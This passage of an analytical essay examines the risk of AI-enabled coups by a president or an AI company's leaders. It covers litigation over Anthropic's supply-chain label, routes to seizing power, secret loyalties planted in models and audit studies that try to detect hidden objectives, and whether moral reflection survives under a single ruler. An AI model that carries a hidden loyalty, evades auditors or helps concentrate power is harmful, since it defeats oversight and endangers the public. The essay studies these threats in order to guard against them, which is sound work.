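Two courts then reached different conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the law Hegseth had used, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

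On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that this exclusion rested on a broader law covering anyone able to disrupt or manipulate the technology, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's public statements. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

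On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

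The government's position has a democratic justification, since voters choose the president but not Anthropic's management. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a system the army relies on. Amodei himself wrote during the dispute that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department does not want autonomous weapons without human involvement.

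This position's weakness is that someone has to decide what is "lawful". In an executive coup, the president's lawyers would decide first, and the army might carry out the order long before a judge ruled against it.

The case is good evidence that American institutions still work in some ways. A company defied the president, sued him and won in one court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of the rival companies OpenAI and Google. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company suing Xi Jinping over such an order.

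The case also shows how little Anthropic could do to prevent misuse. Its restrictions on military users existed only in the contract, and it could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use. Lin agreed that the department could buy AI from any supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the government could therefore still buy AI without the restrictions. General Xu's superiors could likewise turn to other commanders when he refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989.

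The appeals court was also reluctant to interfere in wartime, and in April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. A president who wanted a robot army could expect similar caution from judges in a war or national emergency.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

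In September 2026, Axios reported that Trump had dismissed calls for AI guardrails, saying that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. That safeguard would not protect against a president who used AI to stay in power, though a capable president might well help against dangers that come from the technology itself.

On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* says that signing was voluntary and that the accord appears to have no legal force. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

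According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, independent auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A thorough audit might catch a secret loyalty that a rogue engineer had added, but it would pass a system openly designed to obey the president. The accord's reported terms are all promises by the companies, and none limits what a president may order.

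Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the office that manages the federal workforce, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

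The announcement gave the Force no stated powers, and Clayton has said it will consider what Congress could do. Presidents often coordinate policy through small groups of their appointees, so the Force is weak evidence of any plan to concentrate power. But neither the Force nor the accord would stop a president who had such a plan.

### How likely is it?

Davidson guessed in an interview, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, that the United States has about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. He put the chance at about 2 per cent from existing political trends alone. He gave no figure for the next five years but would not rule out a coup in that time, because AI was improving quickly, the government hardly regulated the companies building it, and the president was already using legal strategies to expand his powers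 with some success.

The estimate is one researcher's spoken guess, and it covers coups by company leaders as well as presidents. It doesn't cover what happens after a coup. To rule permanently, a president would also have to solve the same problems of drift and succession as the party.

The 10 per cent figure may be too high. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the plotter. Davidson and colleagues accept that it would be hard for a small group to take over a country if everyone had similar AI. Several American companies now sell models of comparable strength, so Congress, state governments and opposition parties can get advice about as good as the president's. That would change if the government put the best systems into one secret project.

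A president who trained his AI to flatter him, as a General Secretary might, could also miss the signs that a coup was about to fail. Davidson doubts that Trump would change his mind about tariffs even if a very capable AI told him they hurt the economy.

A president also has limited time, because the Constitution allows him only two terms. Trump's second ends in January 2029. Davidson notes that AI is much better at coding than at controlling robots, so an automated army could arrive after that date. In that case, a president who wanted to rule permanently would have to defy the term limit while he still depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse. If he left office on time, control of the automated army would pass to his successor, who might belong to the other party.

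## Could the leaders of an AI company gain it?

The head of an AI company has no term limit, but he also has no police, army or legal right to give the public orders. To rule a country, he would have to get these from its government or build them despite its opposition.

### What a company has and what it lacks

AI companies often use a new model internally for months before the public can use it. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up research, and that companies may never sell their best tools for hacking or weapons design. A company's leaders have such models first by default, while a president would have to interfere in the company's work to get them first. Companies also control large data centres, and some have tens or even hundreds of millions of daily users. Amodei thinks a company could use its AI to brainwash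 its users. There is little evidence that either companies or states could do this with AI, and users can switch to a rival's chatbot.

He thinks companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Most steps towards an AI autocracy would be illegal for them, or at least "exceedingly suspicious".

A company has ruled a country before. The East India Company, a London trading firm, took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765, and by the early 1800s it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. It had a royal charter, and the Indian states it fought were divided. Parliament began to restrict it in 1773 and took over its territories in 1858, after many of its soldiers rebelled. An AI company would face a much stronger government from the start, though its robot soldiers would not rebel.

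### How big are the companies?

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, which applied on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the company's own account, but investors can sue over false statements in it. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026) report these figures from the filing.

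| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier |
| Operating loss, January to June 2026 | $693 million, down from $2.1 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs, January to June 2026 | Almost $9 billion, up from $2.3 billion |
| Cash at the end of June 2026 | $112.4 billion |
| Future leases for computing and infrastructure | $417 billion |

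Growth this fast is unusual, but the federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, over 150 times Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says that growth slowed in the third quarter and puts the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion.

Much of that computing belongs to other companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, makes the competing Grok models. If an AI company tried to seize power using rented machines, their owners could switch them off.

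The number of companies that can compete may still shrink. *AI-Enabled Coups* compares the business to a natural monopoly, because building a model costs a lot and serving one more customer costs little. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on one difficult science test. But Chinese developers with far fewer chips have stayed about half a year behind.

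### Fewer people who could refuse

Companies still need employees, who can object or talk to journalists. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let it expire. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The staff had more power than the board in that dispute, but they used it to get Altman reinstated within five days.

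AI is taking over some of these employees' work. Amodei wrote in early 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were having AI do almost all their coding. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI build the next AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Both accounts rely on the company's own statements, and a company that sells AI to programmers benefits from saying that AI can do their work.

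Even when AI writes most of a company's code, people still choose the projects and check the results, and any of them could report a crime. If 500 employees would notice a plot, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year would be about 99 per cent. With only five such employees, it would be about 5 per cent. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers, but this helps only while employees can still see those dangers.

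### Four ways to close the gap

The easiest way to get police and an army is to ally with someone who already has them. Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, then led a White House effort to shrink the federal workforce. When the two men quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. They later made up, but the quarrel showed that a president has leverage over even the richest man in the world. A company would be a much stronger partner if the government could not function without its AI.

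The second way is to supply critical systems. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He could refuse because his company ran the network. Anthropic, by contrast, could not see or block what the Pentagon did with Claude. An indispensable supplier therefore has much more power if it keeps running the system after the sale. *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that if one company were far ahead, the army might rely on its AI to design most new weapons, and nobody else might be skilled enough to check them.

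A company could also grow rich enough to build an army. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a hypothetical company that replaces all its employees with AI, produces years' worth of inventions in months and raises trillions of dollars for factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the factories build tiny drones that disable key military and government officials.

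This could happen only if robots were cheap and the government did not act until the company already had an industrial base that it could turn into an army. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but today's robots cannot do most of a factory worker's job. The same paper says that building a private army today would be too slow and visible to hide.

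The last way is to build a secret loyalty to the company's leaders into models that customers and governments buy. On AXRP, Davidson argues that the need for secrecy makes the company's path technically harder than the president's, because a president can openly demand obedient robots. A company would have to keep its secret from employees, customers and testers for years, and someone might later invent a better test and try it on an old copy of the model.

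He also doubts that one general model would control the army's equipment directly. An army would have hundreds of specialised systems, and the company would need to gain control of all of them, even though contractors would review the designs and the army would be looking for foreign spies.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also argued that a leader who had taught an AI to hide its loyalty from others should worry that it was hiding something from him too. He added that heads of AI companies already live well, so even a 5 per cent chance of handing the world to a hostile AI might deter them. Davidson replied that the company could keep some tests that it had never taught the model to pass, and that a company already willing to sell the model would have accepted much of this risk. He conceded that a plotter would have to spread his AI faster than his competitors spread theirs, which would give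 a leader who feared losing control a reason to stop.

Davidson calls his 10 per cent estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States "very made up". He thinks company leaders will probably use AI to gain some influence, but that one is less likely to do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or to succeed at it. He gave two such steps about 40 per cent each, which multiply to 16 per cent, and then wondered whether he should add the company and presidential routes together.

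### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Researchers have begun to test this by giving models hidden behaviours and asking other people or AI systems to find them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers had four teams examine a model with a hidden objective without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, according to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not.

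Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and usually would not admit it when asked. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

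With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best extra tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools for examining the models' internals helped in some cases but did worse overall, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Behaviours that appeared in everyday conversation were much easier to find than average. The investigator noticed an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts.

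These rates may be too low, because the investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models and a stronger one might do better. But a real auditor would not know that there was something to find, and the company might have better AI than the auditor. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that testing from outside rarely detected a loyalty that appeared only in particular circumstances, and that checking the training data worked better. The studies suggest that outside auditors need access to training records and the model's internal workings, which a company could refuse to give.

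An AI model has already shown a less hidden form of loyalty to its company's owner. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The description fits Grok 4, which users saw searching for Elon Musk's posts in July 2025. His company said it had not intended this and changed the model's instructions. Users noticed within days because Grok displayed its searches. The case is therefore weak evidence that companies can hide loyalties, but it shows that a model can defer to its owner without anyone outside the company asking it to. The paper argues that secret loyalties may be easier to guard against than other hidden goals because an auditor knows to look for someone who benefits.

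### What have the companies promised?

Some companies now tell their models not to help anyone seize power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document of principles published in January 2026, forbids the model to help any person or group take extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic asks it to. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, and its rules for its models exclude mass surveillance.

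Refusals of this kind would make a plot harder for an executive who had to use the normal model. But *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that employees often have versions with few safety restrictions. A company can also rewrite its rules or train a new model without them, and outsiders can't enforce these documents directly.

Anthropic's ownership structure provides some protection against a single ruler. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the company's seven founders together hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust run by five people with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, the special share disappears 450 days later.

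These rules are part of the company's legal structure, so they are harder to ignore than a promise. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The structure stops ordinary shareholders from dictating to the founders, but also from removing a founder who becomes dangerous. It would restrain one founder only if the other six were willing to act against him.

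Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators might notice someone using an unusual amount of computing power without explanation. But the companies can set the terms of the evaluators' access, and Mowshowitz says Anthropic won't slow its development unilaterally.

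Amodei suggests further commitments, such as never building or stockpiling military hardware and never letting one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. That law mainly covers dangers from weapons, crimes by AI and loss of control, so a plot to seize power would be a matter for ordinary criminal law.

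### Would the government step in first?

Sceptics have a good case that company rule is unlikely. A company's rivals sell similar models and would have good reason to expose an attempt to seize power. Its employees could refuse to help, its suppliers could cut it off, and its investors would lose a lot of money if the government shut it down. Shareholders' votes are probably the weakest restraint, since Mark Zuckerberg has majority control at Meta, as Anthropic's founders do on most matters. The other restraints would weaken if one company pulled far ahead of its rivals and replaced its staff with AI.

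The government also has powers that no company can match, and companies that obey its orders to restrict their models are not close to taking over the state. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic did so until it received permission to restore them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. OpenAI limited the first release of another model to partners the government had approved.

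Seizing a laboratory outright would be harder. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before, and the government returned them in 1920. When President Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such a law, the Supreme Court ruled against him. In a real emergency, a president might still act first and let the courts decide later.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies, but argues that nationalisation has already begun through government shareholdings, contracts, subsidies and vetoes on security grounds. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 per cent of the big AI companies, and Trump said he would look into taking stakes (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). Trump told reporters that making the companies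 partners "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Altman has reportedly suggested that each leading company give up 5 per cent, which would need approval from Congress. The government already owns a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

Altman has also said that it might be better if the government built AGI, though he doesn't think this very likely on the present course, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes the idea and describes calls for state ownership as the latest case of a familiar reaction to new technology.

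On this evidence, greater government control is more likely than company rule, though full nationalisation is far from certain. Neither government control nor nationalisation would remove the danger of one person gaining total power, and a single government project could make it easier for a president to gain it. Davidson thinks a carefully designed project could be safer than the present arrangement, in which little restrains company leaders or a president who demands unrestricted AI. He thinks several regulated companies would probably be safer still.

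Partial government ownership could even help a company's leaders by giving them some of the legitimacy they lack. Kalash sees this as an advantage, since citizens would share the profits and might trust the companies more. But a government that earned large sums from an AI company would have a reason to protect it from competitors and investigators. Even full nationalisation would leave a president, like a General Secretary, dependent on the engineers who ran the system.

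## Can moral reflection continue when one principal controls superintelligence?

Anyone who took control of a superintelligence, whether a party leader, a president or the head of a company, would hold some mistaken moral views, because everybody does. People correct such mistakes through moral reflection, which means examining and revising their views of right and wrong, in private or in public. If that process stopped, the ruler's mistakes could last as long as his rule.

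The ruler's subjects might not notice his moral mistakes. In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts unrecoverable dystopias by whether their inhabitants want them, in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes. The familiar case is a totalitarian state that its people hate. But people could also be content with a world that contained some enormous wrong, as many Europeans were in the eighteenth century, when their ships carried millions of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic.

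### What does moral reflection need?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case in *On Liberty* (1859) that moral reflection needs open dissent. A banned opinion may be true, or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never hear their own view challenged forget why it is right. Mill thought it was not enough to learn the opposing arguments from one's own teachers: "He must be able to hear them from persons who actually believe them". A ruler who heard objections only from an obedient superintelligence would not meet that condition.

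Mill's own career suggests that debate is not enough. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and *On Liberty* accepts despotism over "barbarians" if the aim is to improve them. He argued in public all his life, but hardly any of the Indians his company governed could answer him.

In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, the American philosopher describes morality as the rules for living together that everyone affected could accept. She argues that nobody can work these out alone, because even careful people often regret their decisions once they have to live with them. Societies therefore have to try different arrangements and see whether people can live with them. Powerful people judge in their own favour and can ignore criticism as long as their lives go on as usual, so the people harmed by the rules have to disrupt those lives through strikes,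 boycotts or escape, which she calls contention.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell ask when people start to care about outsiders at all. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of certain water fleas, which grow spines only if they detect predators in the water. In their theory, people turn against outsiders when they see signs of danger, disease or competition for food, and can extend their sympathies more widely when those signs are absent. In *Précis* (2020), Buchanan names three things that helped over the past 300 years: mass literacy, much greater wealth, and a culture in which people expect to give one another reasons.

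A superintelligence could easily provide literacy and wealth, but the habit of giving reasons is harder to preserve when one person never has to give any. Buchanan and Powell also warn that sympathy for outsiders shrinks when people believe they are in danger, even if they are not, and that some powerful people gain from spreading that belief. A ruler who feared another country's superintelligence could keep telling his people they were in danger for as long as it existed.

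Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill think humanity as a whole should work out what kind of future it wants before making irreversible choices, such as how to settle space. They call this period of thought the long reflection. In Ord's version, humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then takes as long as it needs to reflect, perhaps centuries, while most people carry on with ordinary life. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) favours a world with many kinds of society, free speech and freedom to move, so that better ideas can win by attracting people.

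Buchanan rejects the theory that moral concern widens because disadvantaged groups cause disruption, which puts him in conflict with Anderson. Animals are a difficulty for that theory, since many countries now protect them although they cannot campaign for themselves. Critics of Anderson make the same point about children and future generations, and they object that she draws a general law from little more than the history of slavery. Her account is more convincing for people who can speak but whom the powerful would rather not hear.

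### How people came to reject slavery

John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships until 1754. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious but had no moral scruples about the trade, and he came to look back on it with horror only after a movement had begun to challenge it. Prayer and an active conscience had not been enough to make him question the trade before then. He published his attack on it in 1788, 34 years after his last voyage.

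The British antislavery movement began with small groups and a few court cases. Sentience Institute's chronology includes a 1772 ruling that stopped a master from forcing James Somerset, an enslaved man, to leave England, and the founding of a national committee in 1787. Campaigners then used pamphlets, poems, sermons, petitions from local groups across the country, and a boycott of sugar, the most profitable plantation crop (HistPhil, 2023). In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and the House of Commons responded by voting to end the slave trade "gradually".

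A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the campaign for years. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833, less than two years after tens of thousands of enslaved people had rebelled in Jamaica. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

In a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allan Gibbard accepts Buchanan and Powell's argument that moral judgements helped to cause abolition, and that thinking about what slavery was like for the enslaved mattered especially. He adds that nobody can yet explain why people find a moral thought convincing at one time and dismiss it at another. Economic change probably contributed to abolition too, because industry was giving influence to people who had no stake in plantations.

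But clever people reasoning alone made bad mistakes. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet argued in 1781 that slavery violated human rights, and then proposed to keep most enslaved people in slavery for decades to keep the economy and the owners' fortunes from collapsing. Anderson points out that he wanted equal rights for women at once, and she sees the difference as a sign of bias.

Condorcet is also known for a theorem about the reliability of majority votes. But a vote can't correct a mistake that the voters share, whether they are people or copies of one AI system. His friends in Paris could not have corrected his plan by voting on it, because few of them had anything to lose if slavery continued.

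Enslaved people had information that these debates lacked. Southern slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than northern factory workers. Anderson answers that enslaved people steadily fled north, while there was no similar flow of free workers going south to ask for owners.

Freed people also changed what abolition meant. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) concludes that in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, their participation led to more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have produced. Even the liberator Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who ruled what is now Haiti, ordered field workers back to the plantations under army discipline in 1800, though most of them wanted small farms of their own. Over the following decades, many got them.

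France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon, who had since become its sole ruler, restored it in 1802. In Haiti, the freed people defeated his army and founded their own state. In Guadeloupe, his army won, and slavery lasted until 1848. Two colonies are a small sample, but Napoleon had made the same decision about both, so the difference came from whether the freed people could resist successfully. He would probably have won in both with an obedient robot army.

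### Reforms from above

Autocrats have also imposed moral reforms that many of their subjects opposed. China's Marriage Law of 1950 is one of the largest examples. Seven months after taking power, the Communist Party banned arranged marriage, concubinage and child betrothal, and gave women an equal right to divorce, though no election or independent press forced it to. An elected government in a country of conservative villages would probably have moved more slowly.

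The law was also only partly enforced, and local officials often sided with husbands and parents. By official estimates, murder and suicide in marriage disputes killed tens of thousands of people a year, most of them women. After a final campaign in 1953, the party largely stopped pushing the reform.

The idea was older than the party. In 1919 Zhao Wuzhen, a young woman in the city of Changsha, cut her throat while bearers carried her to a marriage her parents had arranged. Writers, including Mao Zedong, then 25, argued about her death in newspapers for weeks. China's central government was weak at the time, and students and journalists were attacking almost every part of traditional family life. Thirty years later, the party enforced the ideas they had worked out in public. The law is therefore strong evidence that an autocracy can spread a moral idea quickly, but much weaker evidence that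 it can come up with one.

Autocrats also reform because they fear revolt. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II told Moscow's nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below, and he freed more than 20 million serfs five years later. A ruler whose machines could put down any revolt would not have that reason to reform.

When a reform depends on one man's will, he can also end it. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves in AD 9 and withdrew the ban three years later, when landowners resisted it.

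### Has most moral progress come from free societies?

The forum essayist who expects a comfortable life under the party still wants the United States to lead in AI, largely for moral reasons. Over recent centuries, people have given more weight to the interests of peasants, women, minorities, animals and future generations. The essayist has the impression that most of this change began in the West and reached China later, if at all.

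The essay offers little data on this question. It mentions that China came last of 24 countries in charitable giving, at 0.03 per cent of national income against 1.44 per cent in the United States. It rightly puts little weight on the comparison, because formal donations miss most of the help that people give to relatives. The essayist also notes that the schools of thought they agree with are more prominent in the West, but almost anyone educated there would find the same, whichever society was making more progress.

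The history is also mixed. Britain produced the first lasting campaign against slavery, but it had also been the leading slave-trading nation of the eighteenth century. It was not a democracy, since only a small minority of men could vote, but it did have newspapers, local associations and a parliament that people could petition.

China's history supports a narrower version of the claim. In the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care for strangers as much as for their own families, more than two thousand years before European philosophers made similar arguments famous. He lived when China was divided among rival states and scholars could travel from one court to another. His school faded after the Qin emperor united the country in 221 BC. According to the traditional account, he also burned the books of rival schools.

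Ordinary people in China still start moral change when they have room to. In 2011 about 200 people surrounded a lorry on a Beijing motorway and rescued hundreds of dogs from slaughter. In 2020 Shenzhen became the first mainland city to ban eating dogs and cats. The essayist makes a similar point about Taiwan, which has a Chinese cultural heritage but is much more liberal and pluralistic than the mainland. New moral ideas seem to need places where people can argue, organise and leave, and these need not be Western. All three kinds of single controller could close such places.

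### The case for one reflective ruler

A single ruler with a superintelligence might still reflect better than any society has. The machine could draw on every argument anyone has made about a question and find inconsistencies that a parliament would miss. It could explain what life was like for a prisoner, a factory pig or a person not yet born. Animals and future people can't take part in the contention Anderson describes, but the machine could represent them better than anyone has.

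One ruler could also provide time for a long reflection. Rival powers may be unable to spend centuries thinking, because any that paused could lose territory or influence to the others, but a ruler without rivals could wait. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a group might first make society stable in other respects, then settle its values gradually over hundreds of years as its confidence grew. They suggest that all of humanity could do this, but add that a small group in power could too.

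The superintelligence might even work out what the ruler would conclude after further reflection. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they did not. A ruler could ask a superintelligence to extrapolate his own wishes in the same way. He might learn that he would regret his policy towards some minority if he understood it properly.

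Yudkowsky intended the method for everybody, partly because people would otherwise fight over whose wishes the machine should follow. Applied to one man, it would improve his wishes and count other people's only to the extent that his improved self cared about them.

The best historical precedent is Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BC. After conquering the region of Kalinga, he recorded in a rock inscription that 100,000 people had died in the war and that he felt remorse. He gave up wars of conquest and protected many kinds of animals from slaughter. He had no serious rival and no protest movement forced him to change, so his case shows that a secure ruler can change his mind about something important. However, he kept Kalinga, and in the same inscription he reminded the forest peoples on his borders that he still had the power to punish them.

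### Asking, hearing and acting

An obedient superintelligence reflects only as far as its instructions tell it to, so a ruler benefits from its wisdom only if he asks the right questions. If a planter asked how to grow more sugar, it would tell him, and it would raise the subject of slavery only if someone had told it to volunteer moral objections. John Newton, when he captained slave ships, would not have known to ask whether slavery was wrong.

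A careful ruler could give the superintelligence a standing order to report any moral mistake he might be making. This would be a great improvement and take almost no effort, but he or his engineers would still decide what counted as a mistake. A system trained to judge by the party's doctrine, or by a company's published principles, would look for departures from them and could miss errors in the doctrine or principles themselves.

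The ruler would also have to hear answers he disliked, without training the machine to flatter him. Even an honest machine would have trouble finding out what his subjects thought. Research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) found that people who feel powerless tend to see inequality as legitimate, even when they lose by it. One of the researchers, Robb Willer, suggests that this may be why dictators try to make citizens feel powerless. Under a regime nobody could overthrow, almost everybody would have reason to feel powerless. A machine that read their messages might truthfully report that they were content, as slaveholders claimed their slaves were, and if the borders were closed, nobody could show discontent by leaving.

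A superintelligence might get around this by predicting what people would say if they were free. Anderson distrusts imagined deliberation because people often change their minds when a choice becomes real. She was talking about philosophers' thought experiments, though, and a superintelligence could predict people's views far better than a philosopher can. A harder problem is that a ruler can ignore a prediction. In Anderson's account, protest informs the powerful and also makes it hard for them to carry on as before, whereas a prediction would only inform them.

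Acting on a moral conclusion may be harder than reaching it. In 1773 the Virginian politician Patrick Henry, later famous for demanding liberty or death, wrote to a Quaker campaigner that he could not justify owning slaves. He admitted that he kept them because living without them was inconvenient, and he still owned dozens of people when he died 26 years later. Better arguments would have made no difference, because he already accepted the conclusion. Yaure, drawing on the Black abolitionists Frederick Douglass and Martin Delany, argues that being reasonable towards people with an oppressive ideology can even be counterproductive. Douglass told an audience in 1852 that "scorching irony, not convincing argument, is needed".

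Suppose a ruler had an even chance of asking the right question, an even chance of accepting the answer, and an even chance of then acting on it. He would correct the mistake one time in eight. If ten independent societies each had the same chance, there would be about a 74 per cent chance that at least one of them corrected it, and the others could then learn from its example. The numbers are invented, but they show why losing other societies matters even if the ruler is no worse than average.

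### Who may ask, what binds, what can change

We can judge how much room a ruler leaves for moral reflection by asking who may raise a question, whether an answer can bind him, and whether anyone can undo his decisions.

In March 2003 Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old graphic designer, died after a beating in a Guangzhou detention centre for migrants without the right papers. A local newspaper reported his death, and three legal scholars petitioned the national legislature. By the end of June the government had abolished the detention system. The party had allowed ordinary people to raise a moral question and get an answer, but it had not given them a right to do so. The authorities arrested the newspaper's editor the following year, and one of the scholars, Xu Zhiyong, is serving a 14-year prison sentence.

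A moral conclusion binds a ruler if someone else can enforce it. British abolitionists could help elect new members of Parliament instead of converting every slave owner there. In the 1832 general election, held after the vote was extended to more people, many candidates promised to support abolition. The ruler of an obedient superintelligence could also bind himself by ordering it to carry out the results of some public deliberation and ignore any later order to stop. Few rulers would do this, probably because they would no longer have sole control.

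Undoing a decision requires a successor or a rival who is free to disagree. In 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the west coast, and the Supreme Court upheld the policy two years later. In 1988 Congress apologised and paid each survivor $20,000. That was too late for many, but Roosevelt could not stop later politicians from condemning him. China's one-child policy lasted from 1980 to 2015, although Chinese demographers had argued for years that it was a mistake.

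| Controller | Who may raise a question | Can an answer bind the ruler? | Can anyone undo his decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Secretary whom the system obeys personally | Those he is willing to hear | No | Only he can, or a successor if the system accepts one |
| Party committee that votes | Committee members, and others at their own risk | A majority can bind the rest | A later committee |
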